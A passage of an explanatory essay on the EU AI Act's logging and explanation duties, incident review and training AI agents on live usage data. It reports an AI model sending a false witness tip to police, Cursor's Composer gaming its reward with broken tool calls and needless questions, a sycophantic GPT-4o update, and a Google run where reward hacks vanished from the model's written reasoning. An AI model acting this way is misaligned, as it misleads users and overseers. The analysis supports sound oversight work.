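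The extra time should help the bodies writing the technical standards that are supposed to settle much of what Article 12 leaves open. One of these standards is ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, for use alongside a risk management system. A separate European standard, prEN 18229-1, also deals with logging and is the first part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

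Neither standard was finished when *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reviewed their progress in June. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft, and the European standard had gone out for comment. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version of the ISO standard, less than six months before the duties begin. Following a standard gives a company a legal presumption that it meets the matching requirement, but only once the Commission has published a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal. A firm designing a hiring agent today therefore has to choose what to log before it can know what the standard will require.

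### Monitoring the agent and reporting incidents

Article 72 requires the provider to "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on how its system performs throughout its life. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and the effort should be proportionate to the risks. Under Article 26(5), the employer must also monitor the agent according to the provider's instructions and suspend its use if it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

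The Hamburg employer has the 400 results from one vacancy. If its customers' logs reach the software firm, it may have results from hundreds of employers and could notice that foreign certificates fail at all of them. But Article 72 doesn't give the firm a general right to copy those logs. As with Claude Code in the spring, the records needed for a diagnosis may be split between two parties, so that neither has enough.

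Article 73 covers serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The last category matters most for hiring. If the agent systematically marks down applicants whose certificates come from other EU countries, it may be discriminating unlawfully, which could count as a serious incident even without physical harm.

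The provider must report an incident to the authorities as soon as it has established a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later examination of the causes. The firm in the example would want to repair the certificate search at once, but it should first save the old version and its logs. Otherwise the authority may have to rely on the firm's own account of what went wrong.

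### What a rejected applicant can obtain

The Polish applicant should know that the company used the agent, because Article 26(11) requires deployers to inform people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them. Article 86 gives her a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the employer of the agent's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and she believes it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. A job rejection could well qualify, though an employer could dispute that.

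The applicant has no right under Article 86 to see the logs. A market authority can demand them from the provider under Article 21, but the applicant gets an explanation that the employer writes. In the Hamburg case, an honest explanation would be that an AI agent scored all the applications, the company rejected everyone below 60, and the agent scored her 41 because it could not confirm her certificate. That would be enough for her to send the certificate and ask the company to reconsider.

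An employer with poor logs couldn't write that explanation. It could tell her only that an agent had assessed her against the job's requirements, which is true of every applicant. The law doesn't explicitly connect Article 12 with Article 86, but the right to an explanation under Article 86 is of little use unless the employer has the search result and the score.

She may get more from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 15 entitles her to a copy of her personal data, which should normally include her score and the result of the certificate search, subject to other people's rights and trade secrets. If the decision was fully automated, she is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about a woman refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment, the EU's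 Court of Justice held that this information must explain the procedure and principles actually applied. The court suggested that a company could explain how different personal data would have changed the result.

To give that last kind of explanation, the employer would have to rerun the agent with a confirmed certificate and see whether the score rises above 60. Copying the model's written reasoning into a letter would be easier, and neither Article 86 nor the GDPR expressly requires an employer to check that reasoning by experiment.

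### Keeping logs under the GDPR

The GDPR also limits what the employer can keep. Its data-minimisation rule requires personal data to be "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, and its storage-limitation rule bars a company from holding identifiable data for longer than the purpose requires. CVs contain addresses, dates of birth, photographs and sometimes details of illness or disability.

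Agents make this worse because they send the same data to the model repeatedly. If the harness makes five model calls for each application and resends the whole history every time, a log with full content capture may contain five copies of each CV. For 400 applicants, that is 2,000 copies in a system that engineers use for debugging. If the company later has to delete an applicant's data, it has to find every copy.

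The two laws are compatible on paper, but each refers the employer to the other. The GDPR allows a company to process data when a legal obligation makes this necessary, and limits the right to erasure in such cases. The AI Act lets data-protection law override its six-month minimum for keeping logs. Whether storing the full CV is necessary under the GDPR depends on what Article 12 of the AI Act requires the company to log, and Article 12 doesn't specify this.

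A company can reduce the conflict by separating the parts of the record. It could keep the score, the search result, the version numbers and the recruiter's actions for a year under a code instead of a name. It could store each CV once, outside the trace, as OpenTelemetry recommends for sensitive text, and delete it after the time for a claim has passed. This takes some engineering effort. An investigator who arrived after the deletion couldn't repeat the run exactly, but that seems an acceptable loss in exchange for deleting a rejected applicant's CV.

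A company that keeps data to meet a legal duty would need a separate legal basis to use the data for something else, such as training the next version of the agent.

### The tip in the Philadelphia police records

The Act's duties to keep logs are much more definite than its duties to read them. An incident in the United States shows how much can depend on reading them. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026, at 11:27 p.m., Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a real murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved killing and had a form for witnesses. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area", and named a street taken from the page.

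The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they didn't rule out submitting forms. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic believes that the model was only producing example content for the task. That may be right, but a detective could not have known it from the message.

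The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic had a transcript of the run, and the police had the submission in their tip records, but nobody at either organisation noticed for 72 days. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic found the tip because it had started reviewing old test runs. It first reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). By September the search had grown to about 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. Novaknown reports that the review reached tasks with a lower assumed risk last, including those involving the random web pages.

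Starting with the most dangerous tests was sensible because nobody could read everything. Reading 481 million transcripts at one minute each would take about 4,000 people a year. Even an automatic search that wrongly flagged one transcript in 100,000 would produce about 4,800 false alarms. A search also finds only what somebody thought to look for. The earlier reviews looked for models that had reached real systems from tests that were supposed to be isolated, but the model in the Philadelphia test was meant to have web access.

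A narrower check, run daily, would probably have caught the tip within a day or two. A program could have used only the tool calls and addresses to list every form the model submitted on a live website, and a person could have read the text of those submitted to government sites. This might also have prevented later mistakes. Novaknown cites a report that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, one in May and 19 in August. None were processed. It is unclear whether they came from the same test, but anyone who read the July transcript that month would have had good reason to block form submissions before August.

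Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers the tip and other cases, which it describes as having had "minimal real-world impact". That is fair as far as the known results go, but in Philadelphia the impact was minimal because of a spam filter. Nothing at Anthropic had stopped the message. The company says it notified the police as soon as its technical review was complete. But it had shut down the test on the day it found the tip, so it evidently knew enough by then to send a short warning.

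After the report, Anthropic turned off live internet access in its internal tests. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) also reports that White House officials said AI companies must notify affected parties and fix security incidents involving their models.

### Would the Act have applied?

The Act's logging duty almost certainly did not apply. The high-risk duties had not begun, the message went to an American police department, and a test on random web pages has none of the purposes listed in Annex III. The Annex covers some systems intended for use by the police or on their behalf, but not an agent that happens to write to the police.

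The Act also excludes research and testing done before a system reaches the market. This exclusion is of limited help to Anthropic because Haiku 4.5 was already on sale and the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. Another part of the Act, already in force, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents. Even if Haiku 4.5 counts as one of those models, a tip that nobody read is far from meeting the Act's definition of a serious incident.

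Even if Article 73 had applied, Anthropic would have met the 15-day deadline, which runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. Anthropic told the police nine days after finding the tip, and the 72 days in which the transcript went unread wouldn't have counted. The report would also have gone to a market authority, not necessarily to the police whose records contained the false statement.

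Only Article 72, which requires providers to analyse data actively and systematically, could have applied to those 72 days, and it sets no timetable. A provider that reviewed its logs every three months could argue that this was systematic, but in that time a hiring agent could reject thousands of people for the same mistaken reason.

The review also shows a weakness in the six-month minimum. One of the incidents Anthropic found took place in January but was not discovered until August. If the company had deleted transcripts after six months, the evidence would have been gone before anyone looked for it.

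### Are the duties too vague or too costly?

Critics can point to how differently people read Article 12. AAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, connects it with logs of each use of the system and records of the training data and how developers produced the model. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance notes, lists four items that all high-risk systems must log at minimum, but those four come from the Act's list for biometric identification. A hiring agent's logs designed from these notes would record which database it had searched but could omit the candidate's score.

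Defenders of broad wording usually argue that a detailed list would soon be out of date. The argument has some merit, given how often the field names for agents' traces have changed within a year. A law that required "prompts" in 2024 might have missed tool results, which matter more in the Hamburg case. The three purposes also rule out some readings of the wording, since a log that can't reveal an unfair rejection does little to identify risks to fundamental rights.

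But a broad purpose gives companies little guidance on what to record, and a careless company can record as little as it likes until an authority objects. Lawmakers wrote a short list of what biometric systems must record without naming any file format. They could write a similar list for systems that make decisions about people: the version of the system, the information it relied on, the result, and what the human reviewer did. If the standards end up including such a list, most of this objection will no longer apply.

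The objection about cost is weaker for storage. Suppose an agent processes 100,000 applications a year and uses 60,000 tokens on each, counting repeated text every time it appears. At about four bytes per token, that is 24 gigabytes of text a year, or 12 gigabytes every six months. Keeping six months of logs in ordinary cloud storage, at two cents per gigabyte per month, would cost about 24 cents a month. A specialist tracing service would charge far more, but the expense would still be small for a company with that many applicants.

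The main expense is the staff time needed to design the records, control access to them, answer applicants' requests and deal with the authorities. This expense is not much lower for a small software firm with few customers, which is a fair argument for standard tools and for the Act's lower limit on fines for small companies. Larger companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching their duties as providers or deployers.

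Staff also need time to read the logs, but they can read a sample instead of the whole archive. Checking a random 1% of those 100,000 applications at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours a year. A fault that affected one applicant in 200 would appear about five times in that sample. The sample could easily miss a rarer fault, so the company would also need targeted searches, such as comparing the scores of applicants with German and foreign certificates.

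## Retraining on live use: Cursor's Composer

Companies that train their own models have a commercial reason to go through old runs, because the records can become training data. Lin and colleagues improved an agent by rewriting its harness without changing the model, whereas retraining changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. An engineer can read an edited instruction and delete it if it does harm, but can't read a change to the weights in the same way, so a fault introduced through the training data is harder to find and remove.

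### From a run to a training example

The simplest way to train on records is imitation. The trainer picks out successful runs and adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to produce the same outputs. For each run, training tries to increase

log p(output 1 | history 1) + log p(output 2 | history 2) + …

where each history is everything the model had received when it produced that output. The refund run has three such outputs, two tool calls and the final answer. Imitation copies every output in a chosen run, including any that did no good, and teaches nothing about failed runs. It also depends on choosing the right runs. If the trainer chose all runs without an error, the refund of order 4471 would be among the examples to copy.

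Preference training takes two runs on the same request, one of which a person or a model judge prefers, and makes the preferred run more likely relative to the other. In a common formula, the runs have scores a and b, and the chance that the judge prefers the first is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b)). The chance depends only on the gap between the scores, and a gap of 2 means 88%. If both runs refunded the wrong kettle, the comparison could at best improve something else, such as the agent's politeness, and could not teach it to refund the right one.

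In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and each attempt receives a reward. Training then makes the outputs in high-reward attempts more likely and those in low-reward attempts less likely. This doesn't require correct examples, so the model can find solutions that no one demonstrated. It can also learn reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

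Companies often combine these methods. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes training ChatGPT's models first on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then with reinforcement learning that uses rewards from several sources.

A single reward for a whole run doesn't show which steps led to the result. The refund agent's call to `find_orders` was correct, but a penalty for the wrong refund would make that call less likely too. Over many runs this mostly averages out, because the same call also appears in runs that succeed.

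Trainers can reduce the noise by having the model attempt each task several times and comparing the rewards within the group. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this method and an important choice within it, whether to divide by the group's standard deviation after subtracting the mean reward. Suppose four runs on one task earn 1, 1, 1 and 0. Subtracting the mean gives +0.25 for each success and −0.75 for the failure. A widely used version of the method also divides by the standard deviation, which gives +0.58 and −1.73.

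Suppose all four runs solve the task, but the last loses 0.01 for an untidy comment. The division again gives +0.58 and −1.73, so the comment would count as much as a complete failure. Cursor leaves out the division for this reason.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent, and Composer is the series of models it trains for that agent. For Composer 2, released in March 2026, Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor trained the model further on code, then used reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions with the same harness its customers use.

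The reward in these simulations has many parts. It covers whether the code is correct, how concise it is and whether it follows good engineering practice, with penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. There is also a penalty for effort, calculated as

C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] ÷ [k(1 − q)]

where x combines tokens, tool calls and turns, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 0.1 and q = 2, the first 10 units of effort cost 5 points and the next 90 cost only 4.1. The model therefore loses a lot for dawdling on an easy task but little for continuing with a hard one.

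Simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer. The model may also behave differently in a simulation. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes detect that its environment is fake, and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

Cursor's answer was to train on real sessions as well, which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described in March 2026. The company had already used the method for Tab, its model for completing code as the programmer types. For Composer the loop goes as follows:

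1. Cursor serves a checkpoint, meaning a saved version of the weights, to people who use its Auto setting.
2. Software in the editor records how they respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions.
3. A data pipeline turns the responses into rewards.
4. The training process calculates and applies a change to all the weights.
5. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests. If it shows no significant regression, Cursor deploys it, and the loop starts again.

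The whole cycle takes about five hours. (Whether the users have agreed to it is a separate question.)

Jackson and colleagues don't publish the reward formula. According to ZenML's summary of a discussion among Cursor's staff, the signals they considered include whether users accept an edit, whether the code stays in the project, whether users switch to another model, and whether they leave Cursor.

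Live training also can't compare a group of responses to the same request, because a real user makes a request once and gets one response. An easy success therefore looks the same as a hard one. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how an outside team ran into this problem when it imitated the Tab training. The team modified an editor plugin to count a suggestion as accepted if the user pressed Tab within 10 seconds. But it had too few users to train on, so it used a model to score the suggestions from 0 to 10 instead.

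The small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, above the score of a model from the same series with about 20 times as many parameters. The same judge apparently supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so the experiment shows that such training can raise a reward, but not that programmers would accept more of the suggestions.

The tests before deployment include CursorBench, a set of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. Cursor reports a median of 181 changed lines per task, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, so the tasks are probably closer to customers' work. But a test after each cycle can miss a slow decline. If every checkpoint were 0.1 points worse than the one before, no test of practical size would detect the difference, yet after a week, or 33 cycles, the loss would be 3.3 points. Comparing each new checkpoint with a fixed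 one from a month earlier would help, but Jackson and colleagues mention only a comparison with the previous version.

### Why old data are a problem

Cursor uses such short cycles to keep the data on-policy, which means training the model on data that come from that same model. A reward measures how well the outputs of one version of the model worked, and each update replaces that version.

Suppose a checkpoint responds to 40% of failing tests by editing the test instead of the program. Users complain, and an update lowers the rate to 5%. If the trainer keeps using the old sessions, it will still penalise test editing in 40% of the examples, though the new model rarely does it. More of this training could stop the model from editing tests even when the test is wrong. Jackson and colleagues give this kind of over-optimisation as a reason to avoid old data. The old sessions also contain no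 examples of any new mistakes the update introduced.

A trainer can try to correct for this by weighting each old run by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one. That works poorly for long runs, because small differences multiply. If the new model gives each of 500 tokens a 1% higher probability than the old model did, the run's weight is 1.01⁵⁰⁰, or about 145. If each probability is 1% lower, the weight is about 1/150. A few runs with large weights would then determine most of the update.

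A five-hour loop is short enough today because users usually respond to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. But Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before returning to the user. The feedback would then be clearer, because users would be judging finished work, but it might arrive after Cursor had replaced the checkpoint that did the work. Cursor would have to slow the loop down or accept older data.

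### What the A/B test measured

Cursor tested the method on an earlier model, Composer 1.5, with an A/B test, in which different groups of users receive different versions.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users, the duration or a margin of error. They also don't say what the original rates were, how long an edit has to stay to count, how Cursor recognises dissatisfaction, or whether the percentages are relative changes or percentage points.

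The number of users may be the least important of these omissions. If 10% of conversations used to contain a dissatisfied follow-up and the change is relative, the rate would now be 9.69%, or about three fewer in every 1,000 conversations. Cursor would need about 142,000 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, and more if the same users appear repeatedly. With only 10,000 for each version, the difference would be well within random variation. But Cursor collects billions of tokens per cycle, so it could probably get the conversations it needs within days.

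The definitions matter more, because the first two measures are probably close to what Cursor trained on. If so, the test shows that training raised the reward it was optimizing, but it is harder to tell whether the code got better. The drop in latency is welcome, but it could come from less reasoning or from reading fewer files, and users may like a faster answer even when it is no better. Counting how often programmers later have to repair the edits they kept would be a more independent check.

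Cursor has published more about simulation since then. In May 2026 it announced Composer 2.5, trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* (2026) describes another addition, which helps with the problem of having only one reward for a whole run. When the model makes a wrong tool call, the trainer inserts a written hint about better tools at that point and uses the corrected output to teach the model.

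That article doesn't mention the live loop, and it is unclear whether Composer 2.5 went through it. The model was still in service on 5 November, when outages.live's *Cursor* (2026) recorded a fault affecting it.

### Breaking a tool call to avoid a penalty

Composer's first reward hack came from routine data cleaning. When the model produced an invalid tool call, such as one with a missing field, Cursor left the example out of the training data. Composer began to produce invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward.

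A toy model in which a success scores +1 and a failure −1 shows why. An attempt that succeeds with probability p scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, while a broken call that Cursor discards scores 0. Breaking the call therefore scores higher on average than making the attempt whenever p is below one half.

| Chance of success | Value of an attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
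|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| 60% | +0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| 40% | −0.2 | 0 | −1 |
| 10% | −0.8 | 0 | −1 |

Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples, as the last column shows. An attempt is now worth 2p more than a broken call, so breaking the call is never the better option.

In practice, training usually compares rewards with an average instead of with zero. If the model succeeds on 70% of its tasks, its average reward is 0.4, and an attempt counts in its favour only if 2p − 1 is above 0.4. Under the old rule, breaking the call would then score better than attempting any task with a chance of success below 70%. The fix still works, because training subtracts the same average from both scores.

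Discarding an example doesn't directly reward it either. On hard tasks, valid attempts mostly fail, so training makes them less likely and other outputs, including broken calls, more likely. This mechanism doesn't require a plan, although Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke the calls "deliberately". The model also doesn't need an exact value for p, as long as some features of a request, such as a huge codebase, tend to go with failure.

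The toy model also treats a run as one attempt with a clear result. A real run can contain dozens of tool calls, and after an invalid call the model normally gets an error message and tries again. The reward comes from users, whose reactions are hard to interpret. Cursor also has to distinguish malformed calls from calls to a broken tool. If one of Cursor's own servers fails, penalizing the model would teach it to avoid a useful tool.

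The fix doesn't encourage Composer to say honestly that a task can't be done. When p is zero, such a message would score −1, the same as an attempt or a broken call. To encourage these messages, Cursor would have to score them higher. At −0.6, for example, giving up would score better than trying whenever the chance of success was below 20%. But a model can learn to exploit any reward for not trying, as Composer did in its second reward hack.

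### Asking questions instead of editing

Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. A bad edit could lower the reward, but a clarifying question contained no code to penalise, so Composer began asking questions instead of making risky edits.

Some of those questions may have been useful. Suppose the user's lost time counts as a loss of 0.2 points, and the answer raises the chance of success from p to r. Asking is worthwhile if (2r − 1) − 0.2 is greater than 2p − 1, which means r must exceed p by more than 10 percentage points. If a customer with two kettles writes only "my kettle leaks", the agent should ask which one, because the answer might raise its chance of refunding the right one from 50% to 95%. If its chance is already 90%, it should proceed without asking, because the answer could add at most 10 percentage points.

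Jackson and colleagues report that, because of a quirk in Composer's reward function, "the incentive never reverses". They don't explain the quirk. Perhaps a question always scored zero, however clear the request was. Asking would then score higher on average than any edit with a chance of success below one half, even if the answer gave the model no new information.

Cursor noticed in its monitoring that the share of responses containing edits was falling. It changed the reward function to stabilise the rate, which would otherwise have fallen steeply. Fin's pricing creates the opposite incentive, to guess instead of asking.

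This hack could also have improved one of the measures in Cursor's A/B test, the share of edits that stay in the codebase. Suppose Composer edits code in response to 100 requests, and 72 of the 80 easy edits and 8 of the 20 hard ones stay, or 80% overall. If it asks a question instead of editing on half of the hard requests, about 76 of its 90 edits stay, or 84%. The rate rises even though users get four fewer edits worth keeping. The post gives no evidence that this explains the 2.28% gain, but it also doesn't give the number of edits per conversation, which would be needed to rule it out.

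### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, since it can exploit any part of the data pipeline. But they argue that hacking is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation "simply posts a higher score", while real users have work to finish and object when it goes badly, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report.

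The contrast with simulation is overstated. While monitoring Composer 2's simulated training, Cursor noticed that the model left long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes used only the terminal. Cursor added further rewards when such habits appeared. Composer 2.5's synthetic tasks also led to unexpected reward hacking, and Cursor used agent-based monitoring tools against it, according to Plushcap. So people can catch cheating in a simulation if they examine the runs. In the live loop, Cursor discovered the clarifying questions by monitoring the edit rate, and it doesn't mention complaints from users.

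The post adds that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it produces a better model "by definition". This is true but doesn't help much, because reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want.

OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update from ChatGPT in April 2025 is a better test of the claim, because that update also used reactions from real users. OpenAI had added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

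OpenAI believes that several changes contributed, including changes to memory and to how recent the data was. Each had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery. The ratings probably made the flattery worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

A hypothetical example shows how a useful signal can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of 10%, the honest answer wins by 0.78 to 0.63. At 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.75 to 0.70. The two answers tie at 40%, and a team that adds several new signals, each with a modest weight, could pass that point without intending to.

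The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations before the launch, but none of them tracked flattery. A small A/B test suggested that users liked the new model, as would be expected if their approval was part of the reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

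The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, after two days of monitoring usage and feedback, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

Users' feedback therefore helped cause the fault and then expose it. This supports part of Cursor's claim, since complaints from many people can reveal in days what a company's tests have missed. But the ratings had already gone into the reward, where they favoured the flattery. In its first statement, quoted on its forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

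Cursor has better signals than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Its staff have cited OpenAI's case and noted that ratings come mainly from people who like using the buttons. Code that stays in a project is stronger evidence, because it usually has to run, however much the model compliments the user. Broken tool calls and needless questions also annoy people almost immediately, so live feedback should count against them unless the reward function leaves them out.

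But code can stay in place because nobody has noticed its faults. A user may be satisfied for a month with an edit that contains a security hole. In 30 days, a five-hour loop could replace the checkpoint 144 times, and each update could reward similar edits. Cursor could have engineers check a random sample of surviving edits for such faults after a month, and keep the results out of the reward.

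OpenAI promised changes along similar lines. It said it would add tests for flattery, let behavioural problems block a launch even when the A/B results looked good, and give more weight to testers' doubts.

### Training that changes what the record shows

Monitoring of this kind works only if the record remains a reasonable guide to the agent's behaviour, and training can make it less reliable. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures from it.

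Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that happened without any mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the penalty was working.

If the 26% increase applies to the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from 89 to 80. That 10% drop is much smaller than the 61% drop in words about cheating, so the word count must also depend on something else, perhaps how often the reasoning returned to the subject. The word count was a poor guide to how much the model cheated, and even to how much of its cheating it discussed.

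A penalty on reasoning can easily produce this result. Suppose a shortcut that passes the tests scores 1, and reasoning that mentions the shortcut loses 0.5. An honest attempt scores 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and it works 40% of the time. The honest attempt then averages 0.4, while the shortcut scores 0.5 if the reasoning mentions it and 1 if it doesn't. The model therefore scores highest by taking the shortcut and leaving it out of its reasoning.

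This was one small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. But in a comparable Google run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

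The loss matters because the reasoning had been useful, even though it can misstate what caused an answer. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (March 2025) found that a model judge that read a coding agent's reasoning detected reward hacking much better than one that saw only the agent's actions and outputs. In Google's run, a judge relying only on open admissions could have found at most 89% of the hacks at the start and 64% at the end.

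Live feedback could put similar pressure on an agent's final messages even if nobody adds a penalty by mistake. Suppose two checkpoints each fail to fix 20 of 100 bugs, each reported by a different user. The first checkpoint reports the failures, and 15 of the 20 affected users complain. The second reports that everything is fixed, and only five users notice the problem and complain before the feedback window closes. A reward based on dissatisfied follow-ups would favour the second checkpoint because it received ten fewer complaints.

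There is no evidence that this happened to Composer, but the measures Cursor published wouldn't reveal it. If it did happen, fewer users would complain, and the faulty edits might well stay in the codebase longer. Cursor could check for it by comparing test results with the agent's final message in runs where the agent ran the project's tests, and tracking how often the two conflict from one checkpoint to the next.

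## Using customers' agent sessions as training data: GitHub Copilot

Cursor's five-hour loop depends on a steady supply of customers' coding sessions. On 25 March 2026 GitHub, the Microsoft company where millions of programmers store their code, announced that it would also train models on customers' sessions. From 24 April it would use what individual customers did with its assistant, Copilot, unless they opted out. Copilot suggests code as a programmer types, answers questions in a chat and works as an agent on longer tasks.

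### What GitHub collects, and from whom

The change applied to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans. From these users' sessions, GitHub may collect:

- prompts, the code sent with them and the code around the cursor;
- suggestions that the user accepted or changed;
- comments and documentation that the user writes;
- file names, the structure of the repository (the store of a project's files) and how the user moves around in it;
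- ratings, and the use of features such as chat.

GitHub may share this data with Microsoft, but not with outside model companies. It exempts the Business and Enterprise plans, because its contracts with those customers prohibit training without their authorisation. People who had already switched off an older setting for product improvement stayed opted out. GitHub seems to have since extended the policy to Max, a newer individual plan, which Brethof AI's *GitHub Copilot in VS Code review* lists among those covered.

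GitHub also promises not to train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the stored files. But Copilot has to read private files to work on them, and GitHub can use what it reads during a session. The more files an agent reads, the less the promise protects. Suppose a private project has 400 files and each session reads 12 at random. After 60 sessions, Copilot would have read about 84% of the files at least once. Real sessions return to the same files, so the share would be lower, but it could still include most of the important code.

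GitHub's main reason for the policy is that real sessions make better models. It built its first models from public data and hand-written samples, then spent a year adding sessions from Microsoft's own employees. GitHub reports that programmers accepted more suggestions in several languages as a result, though it doesn't say how many more. It also says the policy is in line with "established industry practices", which is roughly true but doesn't show that the policy is good.

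### The objections

HotHardware's *GitHub Reverses Course And Will Train AI On Your Copilot Data* counted 172 downvotes and 66 mostly negative comments on GitHub's discussion page early on. These counts give little idea of what most users thought, because they represent a tiny fraction of Copilot's users and people who don't mind a change seldom comment.

According to Tessl's *GitHub to use Copilot interaction data for training by default*, several people on Hacker News thought that training on someone's code should require their explicit agreement, and that users shouldn't have to find a setting to opt out. *Opt out is not consent* (2026), a post on the investor Brad Feld's blog, makes the same argument and also objects that protection depends on money, since a company on the higher tier has a contract that protects its code while an individual has to find the setting.

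Users who opt out keep all of Copilot's features, which counts in GitHub's favour, but the opt-out doesn't help people who never heard about the change. Opting out late also has limited effect. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) says that once a user opts out, GitHub will stop collecting "from that point forward". Users can also ask for their personal data to be deleted, but this is a separate request that they have to know about.

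### How Anthropic and Cursor ask

Anthropic made a similar change on 28 August 2025, according to Arnon, Tadmor-Levy's *Quarterly AI Update* (2025), a law firm's newsletter. The change covers chats and Claude Code sessions on consumer plans. Cursor has a Privacy Mode setting that prevents training on a user's code.

| Product | Default for individuals | Exempt from training | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
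| GitHub Copilot | Training on, unless the user had opted out before | Business and Enterprise plans | No period given in the announcement |
| Claude, including Claude Code | User must choose | Business, government and education plans, and the developer interface | Five years with training allowed, 30 days without |
| Cursor | User chooses when creating an account | Anyone in Privacy Mode, which is on by default for teams | In Privacy Mode, model providers keep nothing, with some exceptions; otherwise no fixed period |

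Anthropic asked all its consumer users whether it could train on their data. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) says existing users had until 8 October to decide, and after that they had to choose before they could continue. Asking directly is fairer than relying on a setting people may never open. Arnon, Tadmor-Levy still describes this as opt-out, and press reports said the training switch in the pop-up was already on, so someone who clicked "Accept" just to get back to work would have agreed to training.

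Asking users for permission doesn't fully protect them either. Martisiute, who writes for a privacy company, reports in *Cursor AI Privacy Settings Guide* (2026) that she accidentally allowed Cursor to train on her code when she created her account.

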